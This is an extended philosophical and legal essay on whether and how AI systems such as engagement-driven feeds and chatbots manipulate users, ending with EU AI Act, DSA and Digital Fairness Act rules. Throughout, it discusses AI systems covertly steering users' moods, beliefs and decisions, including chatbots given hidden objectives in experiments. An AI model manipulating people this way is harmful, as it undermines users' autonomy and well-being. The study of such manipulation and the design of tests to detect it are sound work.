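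This argument assumes that manipulators must intend their methods. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only to intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. On that view, the company manipulated the baker if it released a program to capture her attention and never checked how the program captured it. Like careless influence, recklessness makes designers responsible for methods they didn't foresee.

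It doesn't make them responsible for everything, though. The company might have tested the feed for months, including at night, and still missed the pattern because it appeared only among people who lived alone. That wouldn't be reckless. If only designers can manipulate, nobody manipulated the baker in that case, even though she lost just as much sleep.

The verdict can also change while the software stays the same. If an employee reads the complaints and discovers the pattern, but the company leaves the feed alone, the company is now knowingly keeping people up by upsetting them. Examining only the program would not reveal this change.

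In Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), Klenk considers fraudsters who use AI a problem, but not a new kind. He is more concerned about well-meaning people who manipulate others through AI without noticing, like the shop owner whose testing tool installs a misleading page. He adds that technology's bad effects rarely come from bad intentions and more often come from neglect and ignorance of what a design implies. If so, looking only for people who meant to manipulate users will miss many important cases.

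### Goals without a mind

Software might not need a mind to manipulate people if it has something that functions like an intention. Klenk took this approach in 2020, attributing "intention-like" states to software agents. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed criteria for artificial agents that also don't require a mind: interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity. The feed seems to meet all three. It responds to the baker, chooses posts without anyone approving each one, and changes how it chooses as it learns. Burr and colleagues note that intelligent software agents are moral agents by Floridi and Sanders's definition, but don't take a position on whether the definition is right.

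Even if the feed is an agent, it may not have intended to upset the baker, since agents do many things by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Their aim is to separate systematic effects from chance ones, and they stress that they make no claims about whether AI systems have minds or moral status.

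Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give one of two more precise definitions of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to do at least as well as any alternative. By this definition, the feed intended to show the baker an upsetting post, because it expected 25 minutes from that post and only 15 from a cheerful one.

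Under Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result of its action if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that the action will cause the result, and benefits from it. By this definition, the feed intended the baker's long visit, since it records and predicts the minutes she spends and is rewarded for them. But it has no record of her mood, and if it can't observe her distress, it didn't intend to upset her.

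Accounts of manipulation differ about what a manipulator has to intend. Klenk's original conditions require an aim concerning the user's behaviour, which the feed has, since it aims at long visits. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make her fall short of an ideal, for example by making her more afraid than the facts justify. The feed hasn't tried to affect her fear, so on that account it hasn't acted manipulatively. If the company connected it to a wristband that measured her pulse, the feed might begin to frighten her intentionally.

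These definitions are hard to apply without knowing what outcomes the system predicts. Carroll and colleagues note that language models and many other learning systems have no explicit model of the world that an inspector could read. Researchers may be able to find an implicit one. There is evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game learned to represent the state of the board. An inspector might similarly find that the feed had learned to represent the baker's mood from how she scrolls, which would mean it could observe her distress after all.

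An inspector could also test how the system adapts. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To apply this to a feed, the inspector could train a copy on simulated users who put down their phones when a post upsets them at night. If the copy stops showing upsetting posts at night, the original probably shows them because they lengthen visits. If the copy continues, there may be another reason, such as grim news tending to arrive in the evening. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering relies on a similar comparison, and both tests depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

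Even if the feed had intentions, that wouldn't excuse the people who built it. Carroll and colleagues say designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, even when the systems behave unpredictably. A company can retrain or switch off a feed, but the feed can't apologise to the baker or compensate her. Evidence of intent is useful mainly because it shows that the upsetting posts weren't a fluke and will probably continue until someone changes the system.

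### Manipulation without a manipulator

In *Online manipulation and agential risk* (a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk), Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt argue that algorithms can't manipulate anyone, because only beings capable of intentional action can. But in their view, a manipulator needn't intend the manipulation itself. A person with a manipulative disposition may manipulate people without knowing it, as long as they do so in the course of doing something intentionally. For example, Sandis's cats sometimes lure him towards their food bowls on purpose, but they also influence him with the urgent pitch of their purring, which they neither choose nor control.

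The chapter argues that algorithms make manipulation possible without carrying it out. For example, a researcher uploads a paper to Academia.edu and tags it with keywords such as "AI Ethics" and "cats". The site then shows it to people who have listed those interests. The researcher has nudged these people slightly, and could do so because they listed their interests. How far the paper spreads also depends on what many other users do. The influence is spread across people and programs, and no one can predict its course by examining each of them separately.

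The baker's feed fits this description in some ways. People post about kitchen fires because they worry about them, others share the posts, and the program promotes whatever holds attention. The baker contributes by lingering over the posts, so on the chapter's view she helps to manipulate herself.

However, Cappuccio and colleagues also say that successful manipulation makes people's behaviour better match the manipulator's interests. If nobody is the manipulator, it is unclear whose interests these are. The company is the obvious candidate, since it earns money from the extra minutes, but then the company is the manipulator. The chapter acknowledges that its position looks paradoxical. It answers that the whole process is intentional in an important sense, even though one can't trace it to the intentions of any particular person or group, and compares it to collective action. That comparison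 seems weak here because the people who post about fires don't share the aim of keeping the baker awake, whereas people who push a car together all want it to move.

Cappuccio and colleagues also hold that algorithms amplify existing tendencies rather than create them. People feared fires before feeds existed, but none of the feed's users decided that frightening posts should appear after eleven at night. The program found that timing by itself, and without that timing the posts would have shortened the baker's visits.

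The chapter warns that criminal responsibility is much harder to assign when the software can't form intentions and no person operates it directly. Because the manipulation relies heavily on users' own biases, the chapter recommends better education, better incentives and control of the media. In a critique of British and European platform regulation, Mbioh similarly argues that the power to direct people on YouTube and TikTok arises from the interaction between users' actions and the algorithms.

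But a problem with many causes may still have a simple remedy. A city can ease a traffic jam by changing the traffic lights, even though no single driver caused it. Similarly, thousands of users contribute to what the baker sees at night, but only the company can change how the feed ranks it. That is a good reason to hold the company accountable for fixing the problem, even if it deserves only part of the blame for causing it.

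Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, use the term "emergent manipulation" for something different. One of their examples is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica promoted a protest movement called "Do So!" to encourage young people not to vote. The firm expected young Afro-Caribbean people to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbean people to vote because their parents told them to. In a sales presentation, its chief executive claimed that this produced a turnout gap of about 40 per cent among people aged 18 to 35 and swung the election by about 6 per cent. Pham and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether such tactics work.

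The campaign reached many people to change the behaviour of a few, and it didn't matter which few, so it didn't have to affect any particular person very much. Pham and colleagues conclude that a group can be the target of manipulation even if no individual's autonomy is undermined. They still require a manipulator, because they adapt Klenk's two conditions to cover someone who aims to get a group to act. In the Trinidad case, the manipulator was clearly the firm.

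Pham and colleagues therefore explain more about whom a feed affects than about whether it needs intentions to manipulate them. If ten million users each go to sleep three minutes later, perhaps none of them has a serious complaint, but together they lose 500,000 hours of sleep a night. To call this manipulation of the group, Pham and colleagues would still have to identify someone or something that aimed at it.

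### Changing the concept

Pepp and her co-authors would rather change the concept of manipulation than conclude that the feed can't manipulate anyone. Their chapter "Manipulative Machines", as Jongepier and Klenk summarise it, suggests that people might speak as if machines could manipulate them, even if this isn't literally true. Chess players do something similar when they say a computer wants to take their queen. However, people would need to agree on when to speak this way about a feed, and those rules could be as hard to write as a definition of manipulation.

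The chapter also considers revising the concept of manipulation to suit what people use it for. In their Cardiff University post, the four philosophers want a concept that helps people assign responsibility for manipulation and prevent some of it. They start by removing the requirement of intention, so that manipulating someone means influencing them in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making.

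This is too broad, as they show with the case of a man who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like a former partner he used to drink heavily with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced him without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

They therefore add the condition that the feature influencing people must be there partly because it tends to influence them in this way. The effect on recovering drinkers is not why the stranger looks that way. But the baker's feed shows upsetting posts at night partly because such posts keep people scrolling longer than they would rationally choose.

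One might object that only the longer visits explain why the program shows the posts, since it would promote them just as much if people had thought carefully and decided they were worth reading. Pepp and her co-authors could reply that these posts in fact lengthen visits by bypassing people's judgement, so the bypassing is part of the explanation even if the program can't detect it. That seems right, but it means two feeds with identical code could differ in whether they manipulate people, depending on how their users respond.

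The revised concept also applies to some animals. If cats purr at an urgent pitch because this has tended to get them fed, and the purring works by bypassing their owners' judgement, then it is manipulative. Cappuccio and colleagues already call this "natural manipulation", so they might welcome the result. Others may think a concept that covers purring is too far from what people mean when they accuse companies of manipulation.

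Pepp and her co-authors call the algorithm itself the manipulator, but they don't propose to blame it. They argue that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms, whatever the individual engineers intended. People likewise blame the owner of a dangerous dog for leaving the gate open, even if the owner didn't want the dog to bite anyone.

How much precaution is appropriate remains an open question. The company could easily have compared what its feed showed at midday with what it showed at night, but it couldn't have tested every combination of user, hour and post. Calling the algorithm the manipulator might help a careless company avoid responsibility for its product, unless everyone understands that the company has a duty to take appropriate precautions.

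### The effect on the baker

We can also start from what happened to the baker. In his account of manipulated behaviour, Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is an android. Othello would have come to his beliefs in the same way, so he would have just as much reason to complain. Klenk concludes that technology can leave people manipulated whether or not it has intentions. But Klenk's account still requires an injustice, so if Othello had become suspicious because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. Applying this account to the baker requires showing that she suffered an injustice, which depends on what a feed's users are entitled to.

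Tarsney's test requires neither an intention nor an injustice. Roughly, AI-generated content is manipulative if it leads people away from what they would choose under better conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from what they would believe under those conditions. Tarsney is concerned with what AI systems write, but the same test could apply to the posts a feed selects.

If the baker were less tired and understood how the feed picks its posts, she might read for ten minutes and stop at 11:10. The feed led her to stay until 11:50, so by this test it manipulated her, whatever anyone intended. Showing her an upsetting post isn't always manipulation by this test. If a mill had recalled the flour in her cupboard, she would want to know about it even late at night.

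The result depends on which conditions count as better. A fully rested baker might not be looking at her phone, and one who already knew everything in the posts would have no reason to read them. The conditions need to improve her judgement without removing the choice she has to make.

The test may also count honest mistakes as deceptive or manipulative. Suppose a chatbot gives the baker the wrong oven temperature because a reliable cookbook contains a misprint. The advice leads her away from what she would do with better information, but few people would call a friend manipulative for giving the same advice. Tarsney may accept this difference, since he wants stricter standards for AI than for people.

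Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out what users would endorse by asking them how much time they want to spend on it next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change in themselves. This would give the baker some say in what counts as manipulating her. But a company that profits when people exceed their own limits has a conflict of interest in asking about those limits or respecting the answers.

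Under a test based on effects, whoever can change the feed is accountable for its results, even if they took every reasonable precaution. That seems fair if being accountable means having to repair the feed, but less fair if it means deserving blame, because a company that tested its feed for months would deserve as much blame as one that tested nothing.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

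Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation depend: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They don't offer a single definition.

Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect a system's decisions, the relevant parts of its environment and its reward. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through some part of the environment, the system has an incentive to control that part. In the baker's case, the choice of post affects her mood, her mood affects how long she stays, and the length of her visit determines the reward. The feed therefore has an incentive to affect her mood, even if it never observes her mood and so can't intend to change it.

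The analyst has to decide what to include in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the baker's mood and draws an arrow directly from the post to the length of her visit, the diagram no longer shows an incentive to affect her mood. Even with the incentive, the feed might have too little data to learn the pattern.

Designers can penalise a system for influencing people, as in the earlier simulations, or limit what it can do to them. They can also train it using a deliberately false model in which its choices don't affect certain parts of a user's state. A feed trained on the assumption that posts never affect anyone's mood would be less likely to exploit moods, provided that the assumption governs what it learns.

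Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree, so researchers need a way to measure how aware people are of a system's influence. Users' own reports may be unreliable, because users may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. In the baker's case, even the company doesn't know. Researchers might instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do.

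Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Janice, who saw through her father's guilt trip and cancelled her holiday anyway, doesn't fit easily into either group. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For instance, a company might announce that its feed selects posts to hold people's attention, then keep showing them upsetting posts at night.

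As a way to measure harm, Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires deciding what would have happened instead. The table gives invented results for the baker, who actually stopped reading at 11:50.

| What the baker would have had instead | When she would have stopped | Sleep the feed cost her |
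|---|---|---|
| No feed | 11:15 | 35 minutes |
| The same posts in order of arrival | 11:35 | 15 minutes |
| A rival company's feed | 11:55 | None, since she gained 5 minutes |

The company will prefer the comparison with its rival. The baker may prefer the comparison with having no feed, although without one she would have missed her friends' photographs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers instead name a "delicate state", the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to change. Someone still has to decide whether this state includes the baker's fears but not her interest in baking.

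Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulative so that they don't have to judge whether it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that students use to learn maths, much as the definition of user tampering includes the cookery site for beginners.

They also explain why leaving out intent would be risky. The feed might show one upsetting post at night as a trial, before it has learned anything about the effect. The post could lengthen the baker's visit, influence her without her noticing and make her lose sleep. The feed would then meet the other three criteria, even though it chose the post more or less by accident.

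### Tests of language models

Chatbots are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can choose what incentive to give them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It builds on experiments by Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives could measurably change people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. The 2026 study adapted the design of their manipulative chatbot to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counteract the chatbot's influence. It measured that influence by belief shift, the change in what a person believes.

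In such an experiment, the researchers already know the chatbot's objective and that they haven't told the participants about it. They mainly need to measure the effect, and belief shift is a reasonable way to do so. But belief shift alone can't identify manipulation, because an honest adviser who corrects a mistake also changes someone's beliefs. The researchers also rightly have to avoid causing participants long-term harm, which makes it difficult to study what months of hidden steering would do to someone facing an important decision.

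A commercial chatbot may have learned to manipulate people without anyone giving it a hidden objective. According to Carroll and colleagues, it could imitate manipulative behaviour in its training data, such as conversations in novels. It could also learn to manipulate from training on human approval, as Williams and Carroll's chatbots did. An inspector who examined only the training objective could miss manipulation learned by imitation, because it comes from the data. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had applied causal influence diagrams to language models.

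Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent suggests a simpler test. Suppose the instructions for a shop's chatbot mention that the shop earns a commission on one of two equally good mixers. An inspector could edit the instructions to put the commission on the other mixer and ask for a recommendation again, repeating this enough times to rule out chance. If the recommendation usually follows the commission, the chatbot is steering customers for the shop's benefit, and the shop is accountable because it wrote the instructions. If the chatbot keeps recommending the more expensive mixer after the inspector deletes every mention of a commission, the cause may be its training. The shop may then know no more about the cause than its customers do, and the developer is better placed to find it.

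## What makes it wrong, and what does the law forbid?

Even if a feed manipulated the baker and the company that runs it is accountable, it isn't obvious what she can complain about besides lost sleep. Philosophers often answer that manipulation damages a person's autonomy, their ability to govern their own conduct.

Burr and colleagues describe two kinds of account of that ability. In procedural accounts, autonomy depends on how a person reaches a decision. In Harry Frankfurt's version, she is autonomous when she acts in line with her higher-order desires, meaning her desires about her own desires. At half past eleven the baker wants to watch another video, but she also wants not to give in to that desire, because she has to get up at six. If she watches anyway, she isn't governing herself on Frankfurt's account.

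In substantive-relational accounts, such as Mackenzie's, it matters whether a person's social and material surroundings give her genuine opportunities. *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the example of a voter who needs a wheelchair and whose polling station has stairs but no ramp. Nobody forbids this person to vote or blocks the door, but the voter has no genuine opportunity to use the right to vote.

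Suppose the video site learns that the baker stops autoplayed videos at lunchtime but lets them run late at night, so it switches autoplay on for her only after eleven. On a procedural account, this adaptive nudge restricts her autonomy because it works at the hour when her wish to watch overrides her wish to sleep. If she were a night owl who was happy with her evenings, the same nudge wouldn't restrict her autonomy.

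On a substantive-relational account, she seems to have lost nothing, since she can still stop the video, choose another or go to bed. That would change if she had to phone the company during office hours to turn autoplay off for good. Like the voter, she would have an option she could hardly use.

A procedural account can miss influence that changes what someone wants or limits what they can imagine doing. After a year of late videos, the baker might come to want to be someone who stays up watching them. Her desires would then agree with each other, so nothing would be wrong by this account. Rubel and his co-authors describe someone who grew up in an insular religious community whose leaders restricted information. This person acts on their own values and may have the money to leave, but the community has limited what they can imagine doing.

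Rubel and his co-authors therefore require both kinds of independence. A person must be competent and have authentic beliefs and desires, and her circumstances must support her. Authenticity is the most difficult of these conditions because past influences shape every desire. They also warn that their example doesn't justify dismissing any real person's values as inauthentic.

### Four combinations of autonomy and utility

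A nudge towards one option makes people less likely to choose the others. Burr and colleagues ask whether this always reduces autonomy when the nudge bypasses deliberation. Making an option less likely to be chosen can't be enough to reduce autonomy, since good advice does that too. Burr and colleagues quote Sunstein's view that some nudges promote autonomy by keeping people informed, and that others help people who have chosen not to make the decision themselves.

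They suggest asking separately whether a nudge promotes or restricts autonomy and whether it raises or lowers the user's utility. The table illustrates the four combinations with the user from the earlier example, who values article X at 5 and video Y at 2.

| | Raises her utility | Lowers her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes autonomy | She was about to pick Y from its thumbnail. An accurate summary of each item leads her to compare them and choose X (from 2 to 5). | She was about to accept a recommendation of X. An invitation to browse the full catalogue leads her to find X herself, after a search that costs her 1 (from 5 to 4). |
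| Restricts autonomy | She was about to drift into Y. The site opens X by default, and she reads it without considering anything else (from 2 to 5). | She was about to read X. The site plays Y under a false label (from 5 to 2). |

People's reactions to two of these cases show whether they value autonomy for its own sake. Someone who cares only about utility will approve of the default that opens X and regret the invitation to browse. Someone who objects to the default must think the user lost something even though she got the better item.

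Defaults don't always restrict autonomy, though. Burr and his co-authors say that a default cuts the user out of the decision and assumes that she wants the outcome. But if the baker signs up for a bread course and asks the site to play each lesson automatically, the default carries out a decision she has already made.

The language app Duolingo is harder to classify. Rubel and his co-authors use it to illustrate the writer Nir Eyal's method for keeping people engaged. A trigger such as a notification gets the user's attention, and the prospect of a reward gets her to act. The reward varies unpredictably, and she then invests something in the app, which brings her back. Duolingo sometimes uses its notifications to try to make users feel guilty.

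Suppose a learner wants to speak Spanish by the summer and does a lesson because a notification from the app made her feel guilty. Her action fits her higher-order desire, so on Frankfurt's account the notification may have helped her to govern herself. Rubel and his co-authors argue that this kind of conditioning undermines the authenticity of people's choices. The learner could settle some of this herself if the app asked beforehand whether she wanted reminders that make her feel guilty.

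### Nudges that prompt people to think

The philosopher Neil Levy defends "nudges to reason", which get people to deliberate or spend longer weighing their options. The baker's feed could pause at 11:15 and prompt her to decide whether to go on. The pause would still steer her, but towards making a decision rather than a particular result. The feed could also improve her real opportunities by showing her options she didn't know she had, such as a setting that ends the feed after twenty posts.

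Burr and colleagues report Keeling's objection that such measures still fail to respect autonomy, because they don't treat people as capable of rational deliberation. Some moral theories rooted in Kant require people to treat each other as capable of it.

The objection is strongest when the prompt adapts to the person. Burr and his co-authors suggest that software may learn its users' "need for cognition", the psychological term for how much someone enjoys thinking things through. A feed could then interrupt only the people it had classified as unlikely to think for themselves. The baker might reasonably resent being classified that way, even if she was glad of the sleep.

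But a friend who asks "Didn't you want an early night?" hardly insults her intelligence, because he assumes she can think about the question and answer it. A pause everyone gets, or one she set up herself on a Saturday morning, is more like the friend's question. So Keeling's objection seems to apply more to some ways of choosing whom to prompt than to prompting itself.

Autonomy can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. Irving's guilt trip helped Tonya keep to her own decision to leave an abusive partner, but many people would still feel uneasy about his method.

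### Does manipulation make people's lives worse?

Klenk argued in 2020 that manipulation tends to lower people's well-being on each of the main theories of well-being. According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Martha Nussbaum's list includes relationships of mutual care and respect, and many lists include autonomy. Someone who manipulates the baker instead of persuading her with reasons fails to show her respect, so on these theories manipulation deprives her of something good in itself.

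Other theories measure well-being by pleasure, by how far a person gets what she wants, or by how satisfied she is with her life. Klenk thinks that on these theories the damage from manipulation is mostly indirect. If a husband makes every decision for his wife, she may enjoy it for a while but become worse at deciding for herself. Klenk expects manipulation to have a similar effect, because it gives people fewer chances to assess their reasons. He also cites psychological research that links a lack of autonomy with lower happiness and life satisfaction.

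The indirect argument is plausible for a feed that someone uses every night, but one misleading notification won't do much to anyone's ability to make decisions. Another problem is that Klenk's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include harmless cases, such as the school that rearranges its cafeteria and the mother who promises chocolate at bedtime. Klenk claims only that manipulation lowers well-being more often than not, but each harmless case makes even this harder to believe.

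Klenk acknowledges that the argument about respect also assumes that what is true of people applies to software. A feed can't care about the baker, even if it never misleads her, so any lack of respect for her must be the company's.

Even if Klenk is right on every theory, a loss of well-being can't be all that is wrong with manipulation, because honest influence can also leave people worse off. People also need another reason to object to a manipulative nudge that does them good.

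### Power that a company hasn't used

Republican theories of freedom, such as Philip Pettit's, support a complaint that doesn't depend on what a company has done so far. They hold that a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else has arbitrary power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. Rubel and his co-authors imagine a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody stops her from voting, but she depends on his goodwill. For Pettit, freedom requires that interference be absent however friendly or hostile other people happen to be.

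Suppose the managers of the baker's feed discover that upsetting posts keep people up at night and forbid the program to use them. Next year, new owners could cancel the rule without telling her. On the republican view, the company may already dominate her, even while the decent managers are in charge.

The more the company could do to the baker, the more serious this is. The husband can stop his wife from voting, but a feed can only make the baker more likely to stay up. She can also delete it, though she would lose something by doing so if all her friends use it.

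The domination theory doesn't explain why manipulating someone is worse than merely being able to. The decent managers and the new owners hold the same power, but only the new owners have made the baker lose sleep. The theory does explain why a company's promise to behave well isn't enough. The baker needs protection that doesn't depend on who runs the company, such as a law that someone enforces.

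Rubel and his co-authors consider the republican theory incomplete because it covers which choices a person has but not how she comes to make them. So they combine freedom from domination with what they call quality of agency, which includes authentic desires and an adequate range of options. A man with a severe addiction and enough money to sustain it forever might not be dominated by anyone, but on their view he isn't fully free.

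### Injustice as the ground

Klenk's account of manipulated behaviour suggests that the baker could complain of an injustice. In 2022, Klenk supported the account by comparing manipulation with deep oppression, in which people's preferences adapt to unfair conditions. The philosopher David Enoch argues that such preferences are troubling because of the injustice that explains them. His argument could help with the case of the person from the insular community. Their values may be suspect if the leaders wrongly withheld information, but not merely because other people shaped them, since everyone's values are shaped by others.

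Klenk sometimes finds the injustice in the manipulation itself. He says that when flirting leads to manipulated behaviour, it does so because it involves manipulative behaviour, which is an injustice. That may be correct, but it can't explain why manipulation is wrong. To explain that, he would have to name something else the person was entitled to, as Othello was entitled to the truth from a friend.

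It is less clear what a company owes the users of its feed. The baker has no obvious moral right to a button after every twenty posts. But a law could give her that right, and a company that withheld the button would then clearly wrong her by violating it.

### Always wrong, or wrong other things being equal?

None of these authors thinks manipulation or lost freedom is always wrong overall. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* calls a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulative, but says a greater benefit may justify the harm. Klenk also allows that many cases of manipulated behaviour are permissible overall. Rubel and his co-authors call a loss of freedom "prima facie bad", meaning bad unless something outweighs it, as a public health mandate might.

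Suppose the designers of a flood-warning app find that people leave sooner when told "most of your neighbours have already left" than when given a forecast of the water's depth. The message is true, but the designers chose it for its effect and would have used it even if it gave nobody a reason to leave. The lives saved easily justify that choice if the river will reach the houses in an hour. But if the water is two days away and the forecast would work just as well, they should send the forecast. The presumption against manipulation gives them a reason to look for an honest method that works.

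Another question is whether every case of manipulation is at least slightly wrong. Klenk considers an experiment in which researchers use tricks on people who have consented to them. He thinks that if this counts as manipulation, it must involve some injustice, however small. But it is hard to say what injustice people suffer when they have freely agreed to the tricks. If they suffer none, manipulation is usually wrong, but not always. The difference matters little for the baker, who never agreed to be tricked.

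### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans only some forms of manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), which have applied since February 2025. Each prohibition has three elements, and a practice violates it only if it meets all three.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | An AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
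| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
| Harm | Significant harm to the person, someone else or a group, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to the person or someone else, either actual or reasonably likely |

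Philosophers usually ask what the manipulator intended, but both prohibitions cover distortion that a system causes even if no one intended it. The Act's preamble adds that a company needn't have intended the harm. This makes the law broader than Noggle's 1996 account, which requires an attempt to manipulate.

The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) complicates this. If a feed's algorithm learns on its own that upsetting posts lengthen visits at night, the feed's maker could argue that nobody used a manipulative technique on purpose. An opponent could answer that the system selected the posts for their effect, and that the Act covers effects as well as aims. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025, but they don't bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the text means.

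The Act doesn't require the influence to be hidden either. Subliminal techniques are hidden by definition, but the preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of and still can't control or resist. Janice's case would fit that description if her father were a chatbot. The vulnerability rule doesn't mention awareness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* gives the example of banks that aim advertisements for high-interest loans at people desperate for money. If an AI system chose the audience and the loans were likely to ruin people, the advertisements could break this rule even if they were truthful and everyone knew why they had received them.

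The Act doesn't prohibit influence that does no serious damage, whereas Klenk, Noggle and Barnhill can all call such influence manipulative. The school cafeteria wouldn't break the prohibition even if an AI system arranged the food. This high threshold is reasonable for an outright ban, because a company that breaks Article 5 can't defend itself by pointing to the benefits, while a philosopher who calls a nudge manipulative can add that it is justified. With a lower threshold, the law would forbid some influence that people have good reason to welcome.

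### The endless feed under the Act

The Act applies only to AI systems. The baker's feed probably counts as one because it learns which posts to show her. The company's removal of the button isn't enough to bring the feed under the Act. An endless feed that showed posts strictly in order of arrival would probably fall outside it, though it might keep her up nearly as long.

The feed isn't subliminal, because she can see everything it does. A regulator could argue that it is purposefully manipulative, citing the company's test, which found that people stayed longer without the button. The company would reply that it took longer visits as a sign of enjoyment. Internal messages might show which account is true.

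The distortion element is harder to establish. Without the feed's design, she would probably have stopped after the five minutes she had planned, so the design did change her decision. But Article 5(1)(a) also requires an appreciable loss of her ability to make an informed decision. She knew what time it was, what she was looking at and when she had to get up. She didn't act on what she knew, and a rule about informed decisions doesn't obviously cover weakness of will.

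One bad night isn't significant harm, but according to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time. If she loses 45 minutes of sleep four nights a week, she loses 156 hours a year. A doctor might call that significant, especially if she already had insomnia. Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add up small losses across millions of users, though it would have to argue that many trivial harms make a significant one.

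Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't help the baker, because being tired at eleven at night isn't an age, a disability or a social or economic situation. It might help her thirteen-year-old nephew if he used the same feed. A regulator would have to show that the system exploited his age, changed his behaviour and was likely to harm him seriously, but not that it used a manipulative technique or left him badly informed.

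### Enforcement against social media feeds

The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, against feeds of this kind. In July 2026 it made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram may violate that law through their infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. The finding isn't final, so it doesn't establish that the features are illegal. But it shows that a regulator can challenge a combination of features without first proving that they amount to manipulation under the AI Act.

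The Digital Services Act also forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but the ban has large gaps. It applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to close those gaps. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Because the test is the interface's likely effect, a breach would require neither intention nor significant harm.

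The ban comes with a list of designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to that list without new legislation. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives examples of what the ban covers. They include false claims that a product is running out, pre-ticked boxes, and messages that shame people for refusing what the business wants, all of which an inspector can look for without first defining manipulation.

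Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. This matters for feeds and companion apps. A companion app that answers a goodbye by saying it will be hurt is trying to influence such a decision, even if no money changes hands. The reply might therefore be covered, particularly if a court sees it as shaming the user.

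Under the proposal, a person's circumstances can also make her vulnerable. But they must be grave enough to impair her judgement, so ordinary tiredness probably still wouldn't count.

The proposal's advertising rule depends on the data a company uses. A ban on targeting people through profiles that contain sensitive data, such as health data, would be extended to all traders. If a guess that someone is depressed counts as health data, the psychiatrist's midnight advertisement would be illegal whether or not it was hidden or did any harm. The bank's loan advertisement might still be allowed under this rule, because debts aren't on the list of sensitive data. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't include it.

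### A right to switch off the scroll

The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026 to protect minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults turn off features that encourage excessive or compulsive use, including endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*) and autoplay (Kennedy van der Laan).

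This would make the baker's case much simpler. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that breaking the rule would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the design was likely to distort anyone's decision. An inspector would only have to check whether the feed had a working switch, without working out when the baker would otherwise have gone to bed.

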